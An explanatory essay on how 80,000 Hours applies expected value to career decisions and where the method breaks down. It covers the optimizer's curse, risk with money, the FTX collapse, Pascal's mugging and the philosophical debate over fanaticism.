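# 80,000 Hours on expected value in career choice, and the limits of the method

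## What expected value is and why 80,000 Hours uses it

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit organisation that researches pressing social problems and advises people on how to do good with their careers. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in July 2011, originally as High Impact Careers, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *80,000 Hours*. Its current name is its estimate of the number of hours in a working life, based on 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years.

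Nobody can know beforehand how much good a career will do, so anyone giving career advice needs a way to compare uncertain options. In *Expected value*, Todd (2021) argues for weighing each possible outcome by its probability. The article dates from 27 September 2021 and was last revised on 8 April 2023. It is a supporting piece in 80,000 Hours' *Advanced series*, a collection of in-depth research now called the foundations series. Todd adds four qualifications: expected value is a theoretical ideal and often a poor method of calculation; impact is not all that matters in a moral decision; people should avoid large risks with resources, such as money, that have diminishing returns (each further unit does less good than the one before); and in extreme cases the theory has implications that most people find hard to accept.

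### Weighing outcomes by their probability

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an action a,

EV(a) = Σ p(outcome given a) × v(outcome)

where p is the probability of an outcome if someone takes the action, v is how good or bad that outcome would be, and the sum runs over all the outcomes.

Todd's opening example is a free beer that has a 1% chance of being poisoned. Todd doesn't put numbers on the outcomes, but if a safe beer is worth 1 and death is worth −V, drinking has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × V. This is negative if death is more than 99 times as bad as a safe beer is good. Almost everyone thinks death is far worse than that, so they would refuse the beer, even though it would be safe 99 times in 100.

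The article's other example compares two disaster rescues. An effort with a 10% chance of saving 100 people has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 = 10 lives, and an effort with a 20% chance of saving 50 people also comes to 10. Someone who is risk-neutral about lives would value either effort the same as saving ten people for certain. Someone who is risk-averse would choose the certain ten, and might do so even if the gamble had a higher expected value. When lives are at stake, Todd favors the gamble if its expected value is much higher. He thinks a 50% chance of saving 100 people is better than saving 10 for certain.

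Expected value calculations subtract harms, which can change how options rank. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Expected value* compares two drugs. One gives an extra year of healthy life in 60% of cases and otherwise does nothing, for an expected gain of 0.6 years. The other gives two years in 40% of cases but takes away half a year when it fails, for an expected gain of 0.5 years (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.5). If only the benefits were counted, the second drug would rank higher, at 0.8 years to 0.6.

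The probabilities are known in all these cases, but not in a career decision, so p has to be a degree of belief, meaning how likely the person choosing thinks the outcome is, given the evidence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose four-part review of the subject Todd recommends, describes a way to find your degree of belief in *On expected utility, part 2*. Suppose you are about to go for a walk and have heard that deer may come and trample your garden while you are out. You can choose between a bet that pays a million dollars if the deer come and one that pays the same if a ball drawn from an urn is red. Your probability that the deer will come is the share of red balls at which you would be equally happy with either bet.

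Carlsmith argues that even people who say the chance of deer can't be estimated still have to choose between walking and staying at home. If saving the garden is worth ten walks, then anyone who goes for the walk and wants their choices to be consistent is treating that chance as below 10%. The same goes for someone who turns down an unusual job because they think its odds are unknowable.

The quantity v measures good from an impartial point of view. 80,000 Hours' *What is social impact?* tentatively defines impact as promoting "total expected wellbeing", considered impartially and over the long term. Equal effects on wellbeing count equally, whichever beings are affected and whenever they live, and effects are compared with what would have happened otherwise. Salary, enjoyment and credit matter to the person choosing a career, but v does not measure them.

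### The long run, and the single career

Todd gives two reasons for ranking actions by expected value. The more familiar one is that someone who repeatedly picks the option with the highest expected value should end up with the most value over time. This reasoning assumes that the person makes many choices, that the luck in one is independent of the luck in the next, and that the results add up to a total the person cares about. By the law of large numbers, the average result over enough independent trials settles close to the expected value.

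Choosing the option with the higher expected value reliably saves more people only when the choice is repeated many times. Carlsmith's standard case is a choice between saving one person for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000, which has ten times the expected value. Over 10,000 such choices, someone who always takes the certain option saves 10,000 people, while someone who always gambles wins about 100 times and almost always saves at least 70,000. Over 100 choices, the gambler has a 37% chance of saving nobody, and in a single choice that chance is 99%.

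A career looks much more like a single choice than a repeated one. People can change direction only so many times, and Carlsmith (2022) points out in *On expected utility, part 1* that they may never learn whether they were on a losing bet. Repetition also doesn't help if every attempt depends on the same unknown fact. For example, someone who spends forty years on projects that all rest on one theory of what helps people has largely made one bet.

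The long-run argument also supports maximising expected value only where each result is simply added to the last, as with lives saved in separate rescues, and fails where each result sets the size of the next bet. For example, suppose a gambler can stake any share of their money on a bet with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Staking everything each time gives the highest expected wealth, which grows by 20% a round, but leaves only a 0.6% chance of having any money after ten rounds. In the long run, a gambler who stakes a fifth each time, as a rule called the Kelly criterion recommends, will almost certainly be richer.

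One reply to the worry about having only one career is that results can average out across a group of people, even though no single person has a long run. In *Be more ambitious*, a companion article on taking risks to do good, 80,000 Hours points out that if thousands of readers pursued projects with a 10% chance of success, there would be hundreds of successes. It also favors a 10% chance of saving 200 lives over a 90% chance of saving 10. Suppose 3,000 readers face that choice. If they all take the long shot, about 300 succeed and save 60,000 people. If they all play safe, about 2,700 succeed and save 27,000.

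I find it hard to object to the arithmetic.

The conditions behind it are more open to doubt. The bets have to be independent. If all 3,000 readers back the same idea about what works, and the idea has a 10% chance of being right, the expected number of successes is still 300, but nine times in ten the actual number is zero. Todd attaches a similar condition to the advice on resources, saying that people should be close to risk-neutral only when they are small actors in their cause and their outcomes are not correlated with other people's. The value of the successes also has to add up, and 300 vaccines against one disease are worth vastly less than vaccines against 300 different diseases.

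Each reader must also care more about the group's total than about their own part in it. Under the ambitious policy, 300 of the 3,000 succeed and the other 2,700 achieve nothing. This doesn't matter to someone who is impartial, because they don't mind who does the saving. But 80,000 Hours reports that the people it advises often want to feel confident that they have done some good themselves. It calls this wish understandable, but possibly a big mistake for someone whose aim is to help. For a reader who keeps the wish anyway, other people's successes are no reason to gamble.

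### The argument from consistency

Todd's other reason needs neither a long run nor a crowd. All actions have uncertain outcomes, so without some way of weighing outcomes nobody could say which actions have good consequences. Expected value is the simplest and most defensible way of doing it, and departures from it can lead to decisions that seem irrational. The need for a rule does not by itself favour this one: choosing the option with the least bad worst case is a rule too. Most of the weight therefore falls on the charge of irrationality, and for that Todd sends the reader to Carlsmith. (The first part of Carlsmith's review appeared in March 2022, so the reference must date from a revision of the article.)

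One argument in Carlsmith's second part uses coin flips. Most people would trade the certainty of saving one person for a coin flip that saves five on heads and nobody on tails. Most would also trade the certainty of saving five for a flip that saves fifteen or nobody. A gamble that saves fifteen people if two flips both land heads, and nobody otherwise, fails three times in four, and some people who accepted both trades will balk at it. But this gamble is the same as making the two trades in sequence, because winning the first flip makes five people safe for certain, and the second trade stakes those five on another flip.

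Suppose that, before any coin is tossed, someone prefers a single flip that saves five people on heads to a double flip that saves fifteen if both land heads. They also know that after a first heads, they would rather gamble the five. If they start with a ticket for the double flip, they will pay a dollar to exchange it for the single flip. If the coin lands heads, they will pay another dollar to exchange five certain rescues for a flip that saves fifteen on heads. They will then have spent two dollars to face the same flip they would have faced with the original ticket.

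If saving any number of people for certain is as good as a 50% chance of saving twice as many, then applying this seven times makes saving one person for certain as good as a 1 in 128 chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is more likely to succeed and would save more people, so it must be better than saving one person for certain, even for someone who will only choose once.

The person who lost two dollars had broken a condition called independence. Under this condition, a preference between two options should stay the same if each is received only when a coin lands heads, and tails gives the same result in both cases. Independence is one of four conditions in a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Carlsmith also reviews. The others are that a person can compare any two gambles, that their preferences never run in a circle, and that any outcome, however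 good or bad, can be outweighed if its chance is small enough. Anyone who meets all four conditions acts as if they had given each outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the gamble with the highest expected utility.

Utility in this sense need not rise in proportion to the number of lives saved, so the theorem does not establish everything 80,000 Hours needs. A reader commenting on *On expected utility, part 1* noted that a person can consistently prefer saving one life for certain to a 1% chance of saving 1,000, if they value the first life saved more than later ones and so consider saving 1,000 people less than 100 times as good as saving one. Such a person would refuse the coin flips at some point in the chain and would never lose money by doing so. To move from expected utility to the expected number of lives saved, 80,000 Hours needs the further premise, which it states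 outright, that helping two people is twice as good as helping one.

Carlsmith has an argument that bears on this premise. An urn holds 100 numbered balls, and 1,000 people, including Bob, will live if ball 1 is drawn. Ball 2 is equally likely, so it makes no difference to Bob if his rescue is moved to ball 2. The same reasoning applies to the others, whose rescues can be moved until each ball saves ten people. The 1% chance of saving 1,000 has become a certainty of saving ten, and no one's chance of living has changed. Someone who values each additional life saved less than the one before will say that moving Bob was an improvement, because he is the first person saved on ball 2. They then have to explain why his life is worth less when 999 others survive with him.

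The case for the gamble is even stronger from the point of view of the people in danger. If 1,000 people are drowning and the safe option saves one of them at random, each has a 0.1% chance of living. The gamble gives each of them a 1% chance, so they would all want the rescuer to take it. They would no longer all agree if the rescuer knew whom the safe option would save, because that person would want the safe option. Carlsmith doubts that this knowledge should matter, because if it did, it would be worth paying to keep the rescuer ignorant. He also limits these arguments to simplified cases, and accepts that people who hesitate over real estimates sometimes do so because of considerations the estimates leave out.

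## Unreliable estimates, ambition and the risk of harm

People who accept that the option with the higher expected value is better still need a way to choose when the probabilities are guesses. Todd treats expected value as an ideal and thinks people should use whatever method gets them closest to it, which may be a rule of thumb, a gut intuition or even a snap decision that saves time. Explicit estimates can help when comparing, say, two global health programmes, but 80,000 Hours seldom makes them for careers.

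Philosophers similarly distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines what makes an action right, from a decision procedure, which people follow when they decide. In an essay on the subject that Todd recommends, the philosopher Amanda Askell gives the example of a gun with a misaligned sight. The shooter wants to hit the target, but the best way to do so may be to aim two feet to the right. Askell thinks people mostly make everyday decisions better without calculating total wellbeing. She tentatively makes an exception for big decisions that people can make slowly, including the choice of a career. So if explicit estimates are a poor way to choose a career, it must be because they are too unreliable.

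### Why explicit estimates go wrong

Todd blames errors in the model and factors missing from it. Someone estimating the impact of a career might multiply the chance of getting a job, the chance that the organisation succeeds, the number of people it would then help, how much each would gain, and the share of that gain that wouldn't have happened anyway. If each of the five guesses is three times too high, the estimate is 243 times too high.

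Missing factors do the most damage when people pursue one goal single-mindedly. In 80,000 Hours' *Some thoughts on moderation in doing good*, Todd argues that someone who pushes hard for one outcome will probably get it at the expense of whatever their model leaves out. The temptation is greatest when the missing factors are hard to measure, because the loss is then harder to see than the gain. For example, a charity that ranks its programmes by people reached per dollar will tend to pick ones that reach many people but do little for each.

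Todd links these failures to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, options with higher scores are still better on average. If huge errors are much more common than hugely valuable options, an extreme score mostly reflects an extreme error. Career estimates made by multiplying guesses are prone to huge errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, constructed a case in which the largest errors go with the lowest true values, so selecting for ever higher scores drives the expected true value towards zero.

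80,000 Hours therefore relies on proxies. It compares problems by their importance (how much good solving them would do), neglectedness (how few people and how little money already go to them) and tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring). It also looks at leverage (how far a position lets someone direct other people's money, attention or work) and career capital (the skills, contacts and reputation that open up better options later). According to Todd, a good proxy must not neglect either the value of the outcomes or their likelihood. Ranking problems by importance alone would not meet this condition, because the biggest problem may be one that nobody can make progress on.

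### The optimizer's curse

A proxy score is still an estimate, and even when estimates are right on average, the highest of them will usually be too high. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and usually both contribute. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it will be disappointed by that much on average.

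A disappointing choice may still have been the right one, because, as the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the fault lies in the forecast and not necessarily in the decision. In *Valuing Winners* (2026), Berman, Zhang and Zhao simulated experiments on competing treatments and found that choosing the treatment with the best result was a good way to pick a winner, even though the result overstated how good the winner was. But in their basic set-up, the treatments' outcomes are equally variable. When some estimates are much less reliable than others, the optimizer's curse can also lead people to choose the wrong option.

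Suppose that careers do 10 units of good on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Someone estimates career A at 60 units, with a typical error of 15, and career B at 25 units, with a typical error of 5. Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian, which means combining each estimate with a prior, here what the person already believed about careers in general. If true values and errors both follow bell curves,

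corrected value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × average

w = s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of true values across careers and e is the standard deviation of the estimate's error.

For A, w is 25 / (25 + 225) = 0.1, so the corrected value is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10 = 15. For B, w is 25 / (25 + 25) = 0.5, so the corrected value is 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 10 = 17.5. B is now ahead, and would stay ahead unless the estimate for A rose above 85. A would also lead again if more research cut its error to 5 and its estimate stayed at 60, since its corrected value would then be 35.

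In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal ran a similar comparison ten thousand times. Each time, 30 imaginary charities had true effects drawn from the same distribution, but the errors in the estimates were four times as large for half of them. The highest estimate belonged to one of the uncertain charities 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the uncertain half saved nearly twice as many lives as trusting the estimates, and correcting every estimate saved even more.

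Christian Smith, a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that real decisions, unlike simulated charities, rarely come with known averages and errors. He calls the Bayesian remedy a wrong-way reduction, meaning that it replaces a hard problem with a neat solution that requires something people don't have. When he estimates the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a brain on a computer) in his lifetime, he thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromises on 1 in 1,000. He doubts that something made from such guesses should be called a prior.

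The ranking in the worked example depends on the prior. If the standard deviation across careers is 10 instead of 5, the corrected values are about 25 for A and 22 for B, and A ranks first again. The ranking changes at a standard deviation of about 7.8, and nobody has measured careers well enough to know whether the true figure is closer to 5 or 10. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the same formula to product tests at Meta, where the spread of true effects can be estimated from past experiments. There is no comparable record of the good that different careers have done.

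Christian Smith is right that nobody should put much trust in figures like 15 and 17.5. His objection has less force against the general practice of discounting shaky estimates, since anyone who compares a well-studied option with a speculative one has to decide how far to believe each estimate. He recommends looking for options that do well under several models, testing models where results come quickly, and learning more about the subject. These are good habits, but the career that looks best under the most models may also owe some of its lead to luck, and titotal points out that relying on gut feeling adds another way to get the ranking wrong. GiveWell takes a middle course on treatment for parasitic worms. It makes no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse, but it multiplies the benefit researchers found by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one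 experiment.

An uncertain option doesn't always need a heavier discount, because the discount in the formula depends on the ratio of e to s. If estimates of ambitious careers are three times as error-prone, but the careers' true values are also three times as spread out, the discount is the same. 80,000 Hours' advice on ambition therefore depends heavily on whether the value of ambitious careers really varies that much.

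### Choosing by the upside

In *Be more ambitious*, 80,000 Hours advises readers to list the long-term paths they could aim for and imagine how much good each would do in its upside scenario, meaning the best 5% or 10% of outcomes. It also advises them to imagine the worst 10%, and to change or drop any path that might do serious harm or badly damage their own lives. Of the remaining paths, it recommends that they seriously consider the one with the best upside scenario.

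The main reason is that a few people or organisations account for much of what a field achieves. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that, among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 0.5% account for more than two-thirds of the total market value. In a field like that, most of the expected value of entering comes from the small chance of a great success, so comparing the best outcomes is a reasonable proxy for comparing the averages. 80,000 Hours also thinks that long shots attract less competition, because an official who backs five failures in a row will probably lose their job, however good the bets were.

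The proxy is only as reliable as the probability estimates behind it. 80,000 Hours prefers a 10% chance of saving 200 people to a 90% chance of saving 10, but this is right only if the long shot's true chance of success is above 4.5%. If the 10% estimate is two and a half times too high, the safer option is better. Much larger errors are possible. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which more than 75% of basketball players in Division I, the top level of American college sport, expected to turn professional, while only 2% did.

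Choosing by upside can make overestimation worse, because uncertainty about an estimate is easy to mistake for potential. Taken at face value, the estimates put the best 10% of outcomes above 79 units for career A and above 31 for B. A's lead grows from 35 units, when the estimates are compared directly, to 48, only because A's estimate is less reliable. After the Bayesian correction, the best 10% starts at about 21 units for A and 22 for B, so B is still ahead. Someone who compares upside scenarios needs to discount the estimates first.

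80,000 Hours concedes much of this. Among its reasons against aiming high, it says that an estimate of the upside is probably hugely uncertain, so the option probably won't look as good on further investigation. This is regression to the mean, and 80,000 Hours adds that it will be worse for people prone to overconfidence and that they should focus on more realistic plans. It thinks underconfidence is the more common mistake among people who want to do good. That may be true, but people can follow the advice only if they know which mistake they are making, and the basketball players presumably thought their hopes were realistic.

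Even with perfect estimates, upside scenarios can mislead. A 10% chance of saving 200 people has a better upside than saving 150 for certain, but is a far worse choice. The method therefore works better for finding paths worth investigating than for making the final decision. It also works better when people can switch paths. 80,000 Hours argues that people who aim high may discover an amazing path, and can usually switch without losing much if they don't. This is a good reason to try an ambitious path if its prospects become clear in a year or two, but a weaker one if failure takes twenty years to show.

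### Risking lives and risking money

80,000 Hours is willing to gamble on saving more lives, but does not apply the same reasoning to money, which has diminishing returns because donors tend to fund the best opportunities first. Todd guesses that returns to a cause as a whole are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of its funding does the same amount of good.

Suppose a cause has $1 billion, and a donor who holds $1 million of it can bet that money double or nothing. With logarithmic returns, the bet is worth taking if the chance of winning is even slightly above 50%. If the donor instead holds $500 million, the chance has to be at least 63%, because winning would raise the cause's funds by half and losing would cut them by half. This is why Todd says that only small actors should be close to risk-neutral about resources.

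Todd's other condition, that outcomes must not be correlated, matters for the same reason. If 500 donors with $1 million each bet on the same rise in the stock market, they win or lose together, and each bet again needs a 63% chance of success. Each donor is small, but they win when the cause already has plenty of money and lose when it is short.

80,000 Hours thinks it is reasonable to give up a certain $2 million in donations for a 20% chance of $20 million, but is doubtful about giving up $2 billion for a 20% chance of $10 billion. The comparison shows less than it seems to, because the smaller gamble doubles the expected amount of money while the larger one leaves it unchanged. Even someone only slightly averse to risk would therefore refuse the larger one.

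### Harmful careers and the collapse of FTX

Diminishing returns are a reason for caution within an expected value calculation, but Todd also limits how far such calculations should govern a career. He doesn't generally endorse doing harm in a career, even when the good seems to outweigh it, and thinks that rights, character and loyalty to friends and family can matter alongside impact. In his post on moderation, he suggests doing the most good possible within such constraints. He accepts that the rule against doing what seems very wrong for the greater good has exceptions in principle, but says that readers who think they are an exception are almost certainly mistaken.

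The optimizer's curse gives even a strict maximiser some reason to accept this rule, because the harm a job does is often plain, while the benefit that is supposed to outweigh it depends on several guesses. People can also do harm by accident, and the risk grows when many people each act on their own judgment. If ten people independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial, there is a 65% chance that at least one will go ahead. Todd lists this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, among the reasons for moderation.

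In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord compares character to a multiplier on a person's impact. The choice of problem might change that impact by a factor of thousands, while the character multiplier mostly ranges between about −1 and +1. But a negative multiplier turns a large impact into large harm, so bad character matters more as a person gains money or influence.

Ord's example is Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he wanted to make a fortune to give away. 80,000 Hours had presented him as a positive example of this approach, known as earning to give. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. According to Ord, customers' deposits had in effect served as security for trades by Alameda, another company Bankman-Fried had started. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

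80,000 Hours revised much of its advice after the collapse. It now uses Bankman-Fried as a negative example, is more sceptical of highly ambitious earning to give, and puts more emphasis on limiting downsides before seeking upsides. It also added material on character and accidental harm and toned down its language about maximising. It lists *Expected value* and *Be more ambitious* among the articles it changed most. The team thought it plausible that Bankman-Fried's willingness to embrace naive maximising had contributed to the decisions that led to the collapse.

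How much it contributed is uncertain. Ord said in the interview that he didn't know Bankman-Fried's motives. He noted that Bankman-Fried had grown up with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, before hearing of effective altruism, the movement 80,000 Hours belongs to. Under Todd's conditions for risk neutrality, Bankman-Fried should have been cautious anyway, because he was a very large donor to the causes he supported. But those conditions only address whether a gamble is a good use of money, and a sufficiently favourable bet would meet them. Ord thinks it would have been wrong to use customers' deposits even if the trades had succeeded and saved the company. Todd isn't sure his own guidelines set clear enough limits to prevent dangerous behaviour, and thinks good governance is needed as well.

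## Tiny probabilities, enormous stakes and fanaticism

Todd accepts that naively maximising expected value doesn't always work, even for someone who knows every probability. The article's examples raise three different problems. A bet on the future of the world stakes everything at nearly even odds. The St Petersburg game has an infinite expected value. Pascal's wager, and the cases philosophers call fanatical, offer a tiny chance of a vast payoff.

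### Betting the world

Todd gives the example of a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world's future and a 49% chance of ending the world. If the future is worth 1 now, and nothing if the world ends, the bet has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. That is more than the 1 from declining it, but Todd thinks most people would never take the bet, and neither would 80,000 Hours.

Todd points out that anyone who keeps taking the bet will almost certainly end the world. After ten bets the expected value is about 1.22 times the starting value (1.02¹⁰), but the chance that the world survives is about 0.12% (0.51¹⁰). The expected value keeps rising only because a world that survived would be 1,024 times as valuable. The long-run argument for maximising expected value fails here, as it did for the gambler who staked everything each time, because the gains multiply, so one loss wipes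 out all the earlier wins and leaves nothing to bet with.

This doesn't show that a single bet is wrong, because someone who bets once runs a 49% risk of ruin and is then free to stop. But the same calculation also supports the next bet, so a person who wants to stop needs a reason that the calculation leaves out. A reason good enough to stop after nine bets may also be good enough to refuse the first.

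The odds are so close that a small reason is enough to reject the bet. The bet is bad if the deaths of everyone alive are an extra harm worth more than about 4% of the future's value, or for anyone who thinks a doubled future would be less than 1.96 times as good. These reasons would not be enough if winning made the future a thousand times as valuable. Anyone who still refused would have to argue that nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives on this scale, or that vast gains add very little.

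### Infinite expectations

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 unit to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on without end), so the total is infinite. Someone who maximises expected value would give up any finite good to play, although the chance of winning even 1,000 units is only about 1 in 500.

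Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, stress the further oddity that the game is better than any of its possible results. Every prize is finite, so a player would always give back the prize to play again.

Pascal's wager has a single infinite prize. If eternity in heaven is infinitely good, any chance of it, however small, outweighs every finite good.

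### Pascal's mugging

The problem also arises with finite stakes. In a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a magical reward the next day. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected value of the offer is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over his wallet. Naming a lower probability wouldn't have helped him, because the mugger would have promised more.

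One reply is that bigger promises are less believable. This works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the stakes rise, so that a promise ten times as large is at most a tenth as likely to be true. Spencer Greenberg raised the reply as a possibility on his podcast, Clearer Thinking, in *Ambition and expected value at extremes* (2022), using a version in which the mugger threatens to cause suffering. He asked how anyone could know that the probability falls that fast. His guest, the 80,000 Hours adviser Habiba Islam, doubted that it does, because someone with the power to cause a quadrillion years of torture might find it no harder to cause vastly more.

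Another reply is that nobody can judge such small chances, so Pascal should allow for his own mistakes. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) works out the consequences in a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. Suppose half of all muggers have a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest, the other half have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. On average the chance is about 5 in 10¹⁷. Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and then promises just enough to make the wallet seem to buy 1.5 happy days. If Pascal guesses 1 in 10¹⁶, the promise is really worth about 0.75 days, and he should refuse. If he guesses 1 in 10²⁰, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the offer is worth about 7,500 days. Pascal should therefore plan to pay only the muggers who seem less honest.

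In Russell's more realistic model, Pascal can partly tell muggers apart, but his probability estimates are often wrong by several orders of magnitude. He should therefore pull unusual estimates towards what he believed about muggers beforehand, much as the Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse does. He should divide an estimate of 1 in 10¹² by 225, which lets him refuse an apparent hundredfold return but not a thousandfold one, and multiply an estimate of 1 in 10²⁰ by about 1,500. Any such discount is finite, so a mugger can always outweigh it by promising more.

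Allowing for error is more useful in real decisions than in the mugging. Russell gives the example of a donor choosing between bednets and a speculative project that might help far more people. Nobody is raising the project's payoff to overcome the donor's doubts, so dividing the estimate by a few hundred may be enough to settle the choice.

### A series of good trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that a series of attractive trades can leave someone with a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, as in the mugging. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years with a probability about 0.1% lower, and keeps making similar offers. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for a number of years written as 1 followed by 50,000 zeros, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in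 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

The exact numbers don't matter. If each trade multiplies the payoff by 10 and cuts its probability by 1%, it multiplies the expected value by 9.9. After 1,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is about 0.004%. The argument works equally well when the payoff is lives saved.

There are three ways to respond. The first is to accept fanaticism and take the last ticket. The second is to refuse one of the trades. The third is to say that every trade is an improvement but the last ticket is still worse than the first. This means rejecting transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

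Beckstead and Thomas don't explore the third response in depth, though they think their argument could reasonably make people more confident in it. In practice it offers little protection, because someone who thinks each ticket is better than the one before will make every trade. If they also prefer the first ticket to the last, they will then pay to swap back, and the devil can start again.

### Refusing a trade

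Someone who refuses a trade has to accept that, at some point, no increase in the payoff could justify a 1% cut in its probability. One possible reason is that value has an upper limit. If 10 billion extra years of happy life come very close to that limit, more years add almost nothing and aren't worth even a slight risk.

A limit on value also affects choices at ordinary odds. Beckstead and Thomas describe two gambles on a coin toss. One gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and one more second of misery on tails. Someone whose limit is close to the value of 10 billion happy years would choose the first gamble, giving up all the extra years to avoid one second of misery.

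If the limit on value applies to the whole world, the importance of helping people depends on how much good exists elsewhere. Suppose wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, so that the world is already near the limit. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would then have trivial value. This conflicts with 80,000 Hours' premise that helping two people is twice as good as helping one. The organisation would have to give up that premise to escape fanaticism by limiting value.

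Limiting how much value an outcome can have doesn't rule out favoring long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose records show that life was always good, though historians can't exclude an unlikely conspiracy to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone if the records are true. Another would benefit a few people, and only if the records are false. If the records are true, the world is already near the limit, so the benefit to everyone counts for almost nothing. The second policy could therefore be the better choice, even though it helps only if the unlikely conspiracy happened.

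People can also refuse a trade by ignoring probabilities below some threshold. Islam suggested such a threshold as a practical concession, while admitting that its level would be almost arbitrary. The simplest version fails because people can divide any outcome into many unlikely ones. For example, a 50% chance of ten happy years consists of many particular ways those years could go, each with a tiny probability. Ignoring all of them would make the 50% chance worthless.

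Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version, which ignores only the best and worst extremes of what might happen, except to break ties. But the exact position of the threshold then matters far too much. If the probability of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is just below the threshold, that chance is no better than a chance of creating one life with a probability just above it.

Ignoring small chances of disaster is riskier still. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, repeats the objection that a rule of ignoring them treats a gamble that almost certainly pays a penny, but has a tiny chance of ending in doom, as if it were simply a penny. The danger grows when many people follow the rule. If a million people each ignore an independent one-in-a-million risk of causing a catastrophe, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will cause one.

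Beckstead and Thomas have another argument that applies whatever the reason for refusing. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Someone changes it so that a win saves 10,000, except that one win in 100 saves only 999. They then raise the 10,000 to 100,000 and lower the 999 to 998, and carry on in the same way. Each change makes the usual prize ten times as large, while the rare smaller prize saves at most one fewer person than before. After 1,000 changes, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who prefers the original raffle has to say which change made it worse.

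### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) argues that rejecting fanaticism has implications worse than fanaticism itself. In the paper's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets, which will certainly save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence in the distant future, and Wilkinson thinks it is the better option even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

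One of Wilkinson's arguments is that if one gamble is better than another, it should still be better when every payoff in both is doubled. People who reject fanaticism must either deny this or let minute differences in probability make an enormous difference to how they rank gambles. They might reply that it is reasonable to be more cautious when more is at stake. This is easy to accept for money, but harder for lives if each life counts equally. *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (Bottomley and Williamson 2024) continued the dispute in *Ethics*, the journal that had published Wilkinson's paper.

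Another argument concerns the Indus Valley civilisation. Suppose someone judges options by the total value of the world, including its past, and is very unsure how much good there was in the Indus Valley. Adding this unknown amount to both a sure thing and a long shot can make the long shot strictly better, meaning that it is at least as likely as the sure thing to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. Yet a person who rejects fanaticism may know that they would judge the long shot no better if they learned the true amount, whatever it was. They can't make that judgement now, even though they can predict that years of research would lead them to it.

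The argument requires uncertainty so wide that extreme totals remain fairly likely. Fanatics also face a similar inconsistency, which Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with two separate St Petersburg games. A fanatic who learned the prize in one game would always rather play the other, whatever the prize was, but before learning it can't conclude that the other game is better.

Accepting fanaticism also brings back Pascal's wager. If a tiny chance of some finite reward is better than a guaranteed one, the same chance of an infinite reward must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine distant descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could build an extremely good society, but if they followed this reasoning, they would probably spend nearly all their resources looking for infinite value, and might never stop.

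Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. This is a good reason not to treat small chances as zero, but a much weaker reason to let someone die for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance.

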